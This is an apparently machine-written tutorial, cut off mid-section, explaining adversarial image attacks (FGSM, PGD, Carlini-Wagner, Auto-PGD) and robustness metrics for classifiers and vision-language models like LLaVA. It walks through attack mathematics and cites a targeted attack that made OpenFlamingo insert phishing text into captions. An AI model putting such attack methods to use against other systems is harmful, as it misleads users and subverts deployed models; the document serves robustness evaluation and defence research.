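# Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack on vision-language models: how the attacks work and how to read robustness numbers

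## What is an adversarial image, and how does a vision-language model take in a picture?

An adversarial image is a picture altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer about it. The changes are usually too small for a person to notice. Researchers first studied such images on classifiers, models that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. Two methods of searching for these changes, projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoAttack, came from that work and became the standard tests of how well a classifier resists them. Researchers now run these methods, or parts of them, against vision-language models, which take a picture together with text and either write an answer or score how well the picture and text match.

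An attack on a vision-language model can make it write anything, whereas a classifier under attack can only give a wrong label. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) altered photographs slightly, changing each colour value by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255. The open-source model OpenFlamingo then included the words "Please reset your password" in its caption for every altered photograph.

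### From pixels to a class label

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A picture of 336 × 336 pixels therefore holds 338,688 colour values. Models usually work with these values divided by 255.

An image encoder turns these values into embeddings, which are vectors that the rest of the model can use. Many vision-language models borrow their encoder from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts from the internet. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, and both produce vectors of the same length. Training compared every picture in a large batch with every text in it. It pushed up the cosine similarity of the true pairs and pushed down that of all the false ones.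 (Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles.)

CLIP can then sort pictures into categories that nobody trained it to sort, which is why the procedure has the name zero-shot classification:

1. Write a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog."
2. Run each sentence through the text encoder, and the picture through the image encoder.
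3. Compute the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each sentence's vector.
4. Pick the class with the highest one.

On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of the benchmark's training pictures.

A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a class. In CLIP, the logit of class k is s · cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ)), where φ(x) is the embedding of picture x, ψ(tₖ) is the embedding of the sentence for class k, and s is a scale factor that CLIP learns in training and that Radford and colleagues capped at 100. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model has done. Here it is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the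 model gave to the correct class.

Suppose there are two classes, and the picture of a dog has a cosine of 0.27 with the dog sentence and 0.24 with the cat sentence. With s = 100, the logits are 27 and 24, "dog" gets a probability of 95%, and the loss is 0.05. An attack that swaps the cosines, shifting each by only 0.03, flips the label and raises the loss to 3.05. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) defines the logits as the cosines without s. The winning class stays the same, but "dog" now gets only 51%, and for an attack that works by raising the loss, the same shift in the cosines changes the loss much less.

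To raise the loss, the attacker uses its gradient with respect to the pixels. This is a list of 338,688 numbers, one per colour value, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value alone increased slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list. Training also uses gradients, but it changes the weights to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture.

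### From pixels to a written answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which joins CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, an open language model. A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, and LLaVA turns the picture into vectors too. The encoder g produces features Z = g(x) from the picture x, and a trained matrix W maps them to H = W · Z, whose vectors have the same dimension as the token vectors. The language model receives the image and token vectors in one sequence.

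The later LLaVA-1.5 is a frequent target in robustness tests. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the input size from 224 to 336 pixels. The model's CLIP encoder has 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), and it cuts the picture into 24 rows of 24 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers, and the projection turns each into a vector of 5,120 numbers. These vectors join those of the user's question.

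LLaVA and zero-shot classification use CLIP's output differently. The classifier uses one vector per picture and ignores its length, since a cosine depends only on direction. LLaVA passes on a vector for every patch, and the lengths of these vectors affect its answers. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that if retraining the encoder stretches the embeddings, it can ruin the answers of a model like LLaVA even though every cosine stays the same.

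LLaVA's developers also kept the encoder frozen, training the projection and the language model without changing the encoder's weights. OpenFlamingo uses a frozen CLIP encoder too, but its language model has extra cross-attention layers that incorporate the image features as it processes text.

Both models write one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the picture, the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, and that sum is the loss:

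L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, prompt)

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) uses this formula for both ordinary training and attacks. Every stage between the pixels and the token probabilities is differentiable, so gradients flow back from the words through the language model, the projection and the encoder to the individual colour values.

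### Why a picture is easier to attack than a sentence

A gradient is a recommendation to make many slight changes at once, and a picture can follow it. Colour values lie in order on a fine scale, 121 is almost the same as 120, and hundreds of thousands of slight changes can add up to a large change in the loss. An attack can treat the values as continuous while it searches and round them at the end, which moves each by at most half a step. (At the smallest budgets that is not nothing. If the attack may move a value by only one step, rounding can cost it half of that.)

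Text can't be changed slightly in this way. CLIP's text encoder has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and neighbouring entries in the list are unrelated. The gradient may point to a small move away from the vector for "cat", but no word has the resulting vector, and the nearest real word may have quite a different effect. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, say that gradient descent is unlikely to work on text because text is discrete. They also showed that the text attacks of the time failed to find adversarial prompts even in test cases where one was guaranteed to exist.

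Images let attackers avoid the difficulty of optimising discrete text. The vectors that LLaVA's projection produces from an image sit in the same sequence as word vectors but need not match any word's vector, and an attacker can vary them smoothly by changing the pixels. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, a 2023 paper on defending language models, says that image-text models first made optimisation-based attacks on language models possible. It also calls the discreteness of text a temporary roadblock, because gradient-based optimisers for discrete text followed. Images are therefore more convenient for attackers, but this is no reason to think that text is safe.

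### What the attacker may do

A robustness claim means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, what they can change and what they have access to. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say which experiment would refute the claim.

For a picture x, the usual limit on the changes allows every image z that satisfies

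‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε, with z a valid image.

The difference z − x is the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget. The L∞ norm on the left is the largest change to any single colour value, so the attacker may change all 338,688 values at once as long as none changes by more than ε. "Valid" means that every value stays on the scale, so a value of 2 can fall no lower than 0.

| ε | Largest move | Range open to a value of 120 | Share of the full scale |
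|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 step | 119 to 121 | 0.4% |
| 2/255 | 2 steps | 118 to 122 | 0.8% |
| 4/255 | 4 steps | 116 to 124 | 1.6% |
| 8/255 | 8 steps | 112 to 128 | 3.1% |

Schlarmann and colleagues describe perturbations at 2/255 as completely imperceptible and say that a user who pays close attention could notice them at 4/255. Malik and colleagues also test at 8/255 as a harder setting.

Some studies use the L2 norm instead, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits the total change but lets the attacker concentrate it in a small part of the picture. Moving every value of a 336 × 336 picture by 4/255 gives an L2 distance of about 9.1. With the same L2 distance, an attacker could instead switch about 83 colour values from one end of the scale to the other, enough to turn 27 black pixels white, and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. That would exceed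 the L∞ limit of 4/255. Values of ε under the two norms are therefore not directly comparable, and an attack breaks an L2 defence only if it stays within the L2 limit that the defence claimed.

The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the budget. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, which are available to anyone if the model is openly released. A black-box attack uses neither. The attacker either queries the model and observes its answers, or makes the image on another model (the surrogate) and then gives it to the target, which is called a transfer attack. Most evaluations are white-box because, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains, full access allows the strongest attacks and therefore the most accurate measurement. A model that withstands every possible white-box attack within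 a budget also withstands every black-box attack within that budget, but a model that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against white-box ones.

Usage varies, though. Malik and colleagues call one setting "black-box" even though the attacker has the weights and gradients and lacks only the details of the random noise the user adds to each picture. "Grey-box", the common term for partial access, would fit better.

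An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular output the attacker chose. For a classifier C with correct label y, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes the untargeted goal as C(z) ≠ y and the targeted goal as C(z) = y*, where y* is the attacker's chosen label. For a model that writes text, an untargeted attack raises the loss L on a correct caption, and a targeted attack lowers L on text the attacker chose.

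### How researchers score the result

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still answers correctly after the attack. If a model gets 75 of 100 clean pictures right and 30 of them right under attack, its measured robust accuracy is 30%. The 70 failures are certain because the model gave a wrong answer in each case, but for some of the 30 successes, another attack might find a z that this one missed. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true value within the same budget. Computing the true value exactly is usually intractable, as Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019.

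Attack success rate measures the same results from the attacker's side, but its denominator varies between papers. In the example, the attack caused wrong answers on 45 of the 75 pictures that the model had got right, a success rate of 60%. Counting every wrong answer after the attack, out of all 100 pictures, would give 70%. Schlarmann and Hein count a targeted attack on captions as a success only if the output contains the complete target text.

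Visual question answering (VQA) needs a measure that gives partial credit, because people disagree about the answers. VQA accuracy typically compares the model's answer with answers from ten people. The model gets full credit if at least three of them gave the same answer, two thirds if two did, and one third if one did. The score for a dataset is the average credit, so a VQA accuracy of 40% does not necessarily mean that 40% of the answers were right.

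The usual measure for captions is CIDEr. It counts the runs of words that a caption shares with human captions of the same picture, and gives more weight to words that are rare across the dataset. The lowest possible score is 0, and there is no fixed maximum. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 scored 115.5 on clean pictures from the COCO caption dataset. Schlarmann and Hein shuffled 1,000 human captions among their pictures 100 times and got an average score of 3.01. A model that scores about 3 under attack therefore does no better than captions written for other pictures.

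### Training against attacks

The main defence is adversarial training, which attacks the model's training images while it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the perturbation δ that raises the loss most on each picture x with label y. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to minimize the average, written E, of those worst-case losses. Schlarmann and colleagues tested CLIP image encoders trained in two such ways, TeCoA and FARE. A superscript gives the training budget, so FARE⁴ was trained at 4/255 and TeCoA² at 2/255. The test budget can be larger or smaller than the training budget. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of this size, so training approximates the solution with an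 attack, which in these two methods is ten steps of PGD for each picture.

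## How do FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack find a perturbation?

An attacker must convert the gradient into changes to the colour values. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that alters the answer, with no fixed limit on its size.

### The fast gradient sign method

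Over a short enough distance, a smooth loss is close to a straight line. Write rᵢ for the gradient's entry for colour value i, and δᵢ for the change to that value. Then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + r₁δ₁ + r₂δ₂ + … + rₙδₙ

The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible. The L∞ limit only requires each δᵢ to lie between −ε and ε, so a large change to one value takes nothing away from the others, and the attacker can maximise each term separately. If rᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. If it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named the resulting rule the fast gradient sign method:

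x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε(|r₁| + … + |rₙ|), and the attack requires only one backward pass. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss on the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

FGSM achieves a larger predicted gain by ignoring the sizes of the rates and changing every value by the full budget. Suppose three colour values have rates of 0.06, −0.03 and 0.01 per step of 1/255, with a budget of 4 steps for each value. FGSM changes them by +4, −4 and +4, for a predicted gain of 0.40. Changes proportional to the gradient, scaled so that the largest is 4, would be +4, −2 and +0.67, for a predicted gain of 0.31. Under the L2 norm, the proportional step is best because a large change to one value leaves less room to change the others.

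### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why adversarial images exist at all. Suppose a model computes its score as a weighted sum of the colour values. If there are n values and the average size of a weight is m, the signed step shifts the score by εmn. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight of 0.001 and ε = 4/255, each value contributes about 0.000016, and together they shift the score by

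150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.4

If the score is the lead of one class over the other in a two-class model, a shift of that size can take the probability of the correct class from 76% to 24%. For a picture of 336 × 336 pixels the shift would be 5.3, provided the average weight stayed at 0.001. (A model with more inputs may well have smaller weights, so the growth with picture size is not automatic.)

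Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each value moves up or down by 4/255 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift in this example is about 0.006, nearly 400 times smaller. Training on random noise also gives little protection against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise of ±ε on every pixel, and FGSM still caused errors on 86.2% of test pictures, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on FGSM images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

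For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation in the box. Logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which FGSM raised to 99% with a budget of ε = 0.25, about sixteen times 4/255. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this budget by arguing that the digits are nearly black and white and that people can still read them easily after such a change.

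Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how much of their weakness the linear argument explains. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) treats a network as a set of regions, each of which is linear. It found that a picture and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this refutes the linear explanation. But in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the logit of the target class changed almost linearly along the straight line from ordinary pictures to adversarial ones, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible, because the slope can change slightly at many boundaries and the line can still be nearly straight overall. FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the original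 picture, and that gradient becomes less reliable as the picture moves away from the original.

### Projected gradient descent

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes shorter steps than FGSM and computes a new gradient after each one. BIM starts from the original picture and changes every colour value by 1 on the 0–255 scale, in the direction of the gradient's sign. It then moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest limit, and repeats. With ε measured on the same scale, the number of repetitions is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 5 for ε = 4 and 10 for ε = 8.

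Mądry and colleagues started from a random point instead and described the procedure as projected gradient descent, a standard technique for optimisation under constraints. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the attack climbs the loss itself.) It runs as follows:

1. Add to each colour value a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture, with one forward and one backward pass through the model.
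3. Move every colour value by a fixed step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result onto the ε-ball, the set of all pictures within ε of the original. Any value that has moved too far goes back to the limit.
5. Clip to valid pixels, so that no value lies below 0 or above 255.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times.
7. Restart from a new random point as often as the computing budget allows. The attack has succeeded if any run produces a wrong answer.

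In one line, with Π for the projection and clipping together:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Under the L∞ norm the ε-ball is a box, so Π clips each value separately. If the signed step moves value i to zᵢ, Π returns min(255, xᵢ + ε, max(0, xᵢ − ε, zᵢ)). Kurakin and colleagues had already used this formula for BIM.

The step size and the number of steps determine how much of the box one run can reach. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2. A run can therefore move each pixel value by up to 14, which is enough to reach any edge of the box from the original picture but not to cross the box's full width of 16.

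PGD is restarted from different random points because the loss has many separate peaks within the box, and a run that climbs one will not find the others. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several pictures and found peaks that were far apart but very similar in height, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. Restarts can still help when the peaks are similar in height, because a slightly higher loss can be enough to change the predicted label of a borderline picture.

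### Three colour values, step by step

A small invented example shows where PGD gains over FGSM. Suppose a two-class model looks at only three colour values, which start at 120, 200 and 2. Let a, b and c be the changes to them, in steps of 255, and let the loss be

L = 0.50 + 0.10a + 0.04b − 0.03ab − 0.05c

The ab term makes the gradient for the second value depend on the first. That gradient is 0.04 − 0.03a, which is positive at the original picture and becomes negative when a exceeds 1.33. With two classes, the label changes when the loss exceeds 0.69, because the correct class then has a probability below 50%.

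The budget is 4 steps. PGD uses a step size of 2 and, to keep the comparison simple, starts from the original picture.

| | Signs of the gradient | Values after projection and clipping | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | | 120, 200, 2 | 0.50 |
| FGSM | +, +, − | 124, 204, 0 | 0.68 |
| PGD, step 1 | +, +, − | 122, 202, 0 | 0.76 |
| PGD, step 2 | +, −, − | 124, 200, 0 | 1.00 |
| PGD, step 3 | +, −, − | 124, 198, 0 | 1.16 |
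| PGD, step 4 | +, −, − | 124, 196, 0 | 1.32 |

FGSM raises the second value to the limit of the budget, because raising it increased the loss at the starting point. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 1.16 there, but the real loss is 0.68, and the model still gives the correct class a probability of 51%. PGD makes the same move at first. At step 2 it computes a new gradient, in which the sign for the second value has changed, so it lowers that value. It ends with a loss of 1.32, the highest possible within the budget, and a probability of 27% for the correct class.

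Projection and clipping affect the other two values. At step 3 the signed step takes the first value to 126, and projection returns it to 124. The third value reaches 0 at step 1, and clipping stops it from going negative at every later step, even though the budget alone would allow −2.

A longer single step is not necessarily a stronger attack. In this example, FGSM would have succeeded with half the budget, because its step would then have ended where PGD's first step did. Something similar happens on real networks. When Kurakin and colleagues tested FGSM on the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, accuracy stayed roughly level from the smallest budgets up to 32/255, and only then began to fall.

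In this example, the loss also has a lower peak of 0.84, at the corner where the first value has fallen to 116 and the second has risen to 204. A run that starts at 119 and 204 moves to that corner and stays there, because every further signed step points out of the box. Restarting from a different point can reach the higher peak.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD needs a budget before it can start. Carlini and Wagner left the budget open and looked for the smallest perturbation that makes a classifier C choose a target class t:

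minimise ‖δ‖₂² such that C(x + δ) = t and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

Gradient descent can't handle this directly. The class changes abruptly at a boundary and stays constant everywhere else, so C has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a function f that is zero or negative when the model picks the target class. They compared seven candidates and chose one based on the logits, written Z:

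f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The difference inside f is the margin, the lead of the strongest other class over the target. If the target for the dog picture is "cat", and the logits are 27 for "dog" and 24 for "cat", f is 3. It falls to 0 when the two logits are equal. The constant κ sets how far the attack should continue beyond that point. At κ = 0, going further does not lower f, which suits a search for the smallest perturbation. At κ = 5, the attack continues until "cat" leads by 5. This takes a larger perturbation, and the model misclassifies the image with more confidence.

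Carlini and Wagner ran only targeted attacks. An untargeted version, given in the code library *Torchattacks* (2020), uses the difference between the score of the correct class y and the highest score of any other class, max(Z(x′)ᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Z(x′)ᵢ, −κ). Many papers call this margin the "CW loss" and use it inside other attacks. In the tables of Mądry and colleagues, for instance, "CW" means PGD run on the margin loss with a fixed budget, not the attack described in this section.

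The attack then puts the distance and the margin into one sum, which a gradient method can minimise:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

Pixels still have to stay valid. PGD clips them after each step, but Carlini and Wagner were concerned that clipping would interfere with optimisers that carry information over from earlier steps. They introduced a new variable w for each colour value and set

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

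Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, x′ᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and the optimiser can move w freely. A fully black or white value would need an infinite w. The code library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) avoids this by shrinking the values slightly before converting them. The change of variables made little difference. With the chosen f and random targets on handwritten digits, the average L2 distance was 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 with clipping after each step.

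The constant c matters much more. Suppose the margin is 3 at the original picture and falls by 20 for each unit of distance d in the best direction. The attack minimises d² + c · max(3 − 20d, 0). With c = 0.01, the minimum lies at d = 0.10, where the margin is still 1, so the attack fails because the penalty on distance outweighs the gain from changing the class. With c = 0.02, the minimum lies at d = 0.15, exactly on the boundary between the classes. The lowest c that reaches the boundary is 0.015.

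In theory, any larger c gives the same answer in this example. On a real network, a large c makes the first steps move towards the target class regardless of distance, and the search often ends at a needlessly large perturbation. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to look for the smallest c that works. They raise c after a failure, lower it after a success, and keep the closest successful picture. In their comparison of loss functions, they tried 20 values of c per picture and ran 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser for each, a total of 200,000 steps per picture compared with perhaps 20 for PGD.

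This is the L2 version. For the L∞ version, Carlini and Wagner penalise every change above a threshold τ instead of using ‖δ‖∞ as the distance. That norm depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent would shrink the largest change while the second largest grew past it, and then go back and forth between the two. The threshold starts at 1, and the attack lowers it by 10% each time all changes fit below it.

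Carlini and Wagner also had to account for rounding because their perturbations could be very small. They rounded each colour value to a whole number and, where this weakened the attack, restored its success by changing one pixel value at a time. On ImageNet, their L∞ attack could make Inception v3 output any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

Carlini and Wagner built their attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that at the time seemed to stop nearly every known attack. It trains a network so that its logits are about a hundred times larger than usual. The earlier attacks they tried on it all failed, but theirs succeeded on every picture, in most cases with perturbations only slightly larger than on an undefended network.

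On undefended networks, the Carlini-Wagner attack found much closer adversarial images than earlier attacks under L2, but under L∞ its distances were only about as good as BIM's, with somewhat more successes on the hardest ImageNet targets. It also does poorly when computation is limited. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) allowed each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per picture, and gave it a score that would reach 100% if, on every picture, it matched the smallest perturbation found by any attack. Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner scored 62.5%, about the same as FGSM, while BIM scored 94.6%. This is hardly a fair test of a method designed for 200,000 steps, but the result helps explain why L∞ evaluations mostly use PGD and attacks derived from it.

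Newer attacks find small perturbations with less computation. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) introduces FMN, which adjusts the radius of the ball during a single run instead of rerunning the search for every c. It shrinks the radius after a success and widens it after a failure.

### Smallest distance, or accuracy at a fixed budget?

A minimum-distance attack produces a distance for each picture, and papers often report the median. This is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. A fixed-budget attack such as PGD produces a robust accuracy at one ε. The two are linked by a simple formula, which Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use to draw a whole curve. If d(x) is the smallest distance for picture x, with d(x) = 0 for a picture that the model already gets wrong, then

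robust accuracy at ε = share of pictures with d(x) > ε

The median is one point on this curve, read from the other axis. It can rank models differently from a robust accuracy, as two invented models with five pictures each show:

| | Smallest distances, in steps of 255 | Median | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | at 4/255 | at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 1, 6, 7, 9 | 6 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
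| Model B | 3, 3, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 100% | 60% | 0% |

Model A has the better median, but two of its five pictures fail after a change of a single step, so model B is the better choice for someone worried about attacks at 2/255. The median is more useful for judging how much change a typical picture can take. Judged by robust accuracy at 4/255, the models seem equally good.

The curves of real models also cross. Scionis and colleagues measured 30 robust image classifiers and found that 17 of the 20 trained on CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking when ε changed. Under L∞, they saw only one pair of curves cross at a budget above the usual reference value, so the problem is less severe for the norm most vision-language studies use.

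The smallest distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum distance, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A Carlini-Wagner image at κ = 0 sits at the boundary between two classes, so a small disturbance may restore the correct answer. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so its images tend to use most of the budget and lie further past the boundary.

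### Two weak points of PGD

PGD keeps the same step size throughout, and the right size is hard to know beforehand. Suppose the loss is highest when a certain colour value has risen by 1. If the attack starts from the original picture with a step size of 2, the value alternates between +2 and 0 and never reaches the peak. A step size of 0.1 would get very close to it, but twenty steps of 0.1 cover a distance of only 2, which is too short if another value needs to move by 4.

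In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that PGD's loss levels off after a few steps unless the step size is extremely small, which doesn't lead to better results either. They concluded that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. Attacks with a fixed step size also did less well in the rankings by Cinà and colleagues. None came first under any norm, although BIM and PGD made the top five for L∞ on CIFAR-10.

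The cross-entropy loss is the other weak point. With zᵢ for the logit of class i and pᵢ for its probability, the gradient of the loss for correct class y is

∇ₓL = −(1 − pᵧ)∇ₓzᵧ + Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ

If the model is almost certain of the correct class, then 1 − pᵧ and the probabilities of all the other classes are close to zero, and so is the whole gradient. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient does no harm unless the computer rounds it to exactly zero, which loses the sign.

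In the earlier dog picture, the logits are 27 and 24, so the probability of "cat" is about 5% and the gradient is usable. If the model's logits are all multiplied by 100, its decision on every picture stays the same, but the probability of "cat" here falls to about 10⁻¹³⁰, too small for the 32-bit numbers in which networks usually compute. The gradient becomes zero, so PGD has no sign to follow, and the picture counts as robust because the attack has barely moved it. Defensive distillation stopped several older attacks in this way.

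Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD achieved very little. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the model's decisions, made PGD work much better.

The margin loss avoids this because its gradient is the difference between two logit gradients and is not scaled down by probabilities. How much it helps depends on the model. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD left an accuracy of 45.8% with cross-entropy and 46.8% with the margin loss, so the margin loss did not help. Across the 43 defended models that Croce and Hein compared, the best of their PGD settings left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the margin loss. But the margin still scales with the logits, so an extreme rescaling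 could in principle defeat this loss too. Croce and Hein therefore replaced PGD's step rule with Auto-PGD (APGD) and its loss with one that does not depend on the scale of the logits.

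## How does AutoAttack work, and why does it combine four attacks?

AutoAttack runs up to four attacks on each picture and counts the picture as robust only if all of them fail. Two of the four are versions of APGD, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and Square Attack uses no gradients. Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance, so someone testing a new defence has no settings to tune badly.

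### Auto-PGD

APGD takes signed steps like PGD, but it adjusts the step size during the run, so the user chooses only the number of iterations. The first step size is 2ε (8 for a budget of 4), the full width of the box, so one step can move a colour value from one limit to the other.

Each iteration starts with an ordinary PGD step of size η from the current picture x⁽ᵏ⁾ to a provisional picture z:

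z = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

The attack then combines this step with its previous move:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.75(z − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + 0.25(x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) )

The last term is called momentum. Suppose a colour value rose by 4 in the previous iteration and the provisional step would lower it by 4. The actual move is 0.75 × (−4) + 0.25 × 4 = −2. Momentum therefore dampens the back-and-forth movement that a large fixed step can cause. If the provisional step would instead raise the value by 4 again, the actual move is the full 4.

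At certain checkpoints the attack decides whether to halve the step size. As fractions of the whole run, the checkpoints are p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22 and then

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06)

Each interval is 0.03 shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 0.06. A run of 100 iterations has intervals of 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, which puts the checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

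1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

At iteration 22, for example, at least 17 of the 22 steps must have raised the loss for the first condition to leave the step size unchanged. The second condition catches cycles. If the loss repeatedly rises from 1.0 to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 and then drops back to 1.0, three out of every four steps raise it, which is just enough to pass the first condition, but the loss never exceeds 1.3.

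After halving the step size, APGD restarts from the picture with the highest loss so far. With a perturbation budget of 4, a step size that is halved at every checkpoint falls from 8 to 1 after iteration 57 and to 0.5 after iteration 70. The attack therefore moves around the whole box in its early iterations and refines the best picture it has found in its later ones. A run of 1,000 iterations reaches its first checkpoint at iteration 220, so it explores for longer. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss rose more slowly in runs with more iterations but ended higher.

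The new step rule often helped, but only slightly on average. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, on 43 defended models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat all six on 32 of the models. The models' average robust accuracy was 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the best single PGD setting. APGD lost mainly on models where a constant step of 2ε worked best, and steps that large are closer to random search than to following the gradient. These models probably had gradient masking, meaning that their gradients were of little use to an attack even though adversarial images existed. Changing the loss made a bigger difference. With the loss that Croce and Hein designed, average robust accuracy under APGD fell to 48.5%.

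### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

PGD's other weakness is that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes when the logits are too large, and no step rule can fix this. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient becomes exactly zero once the gap between the top two logits is a little over 100. The gap for the dog picture is 3, so multiplying the logits by 35 makes the gradient zero.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, tested PGD with cross-entropy on a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues had trained with a new loss. The network's robust accuracy was 90.2%. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, the same attack reduced robust accuracy to 12.9%, and with a larger step size it reduced it to 2.5%.

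Dividing by a constant works if the tester suspects the problem and finds a suitable constant. Croce and Hein instead removed the scale from the loss itself with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = −(zᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival, as in the margin loss. To see what the denominator does, give the dog picture two more classes:

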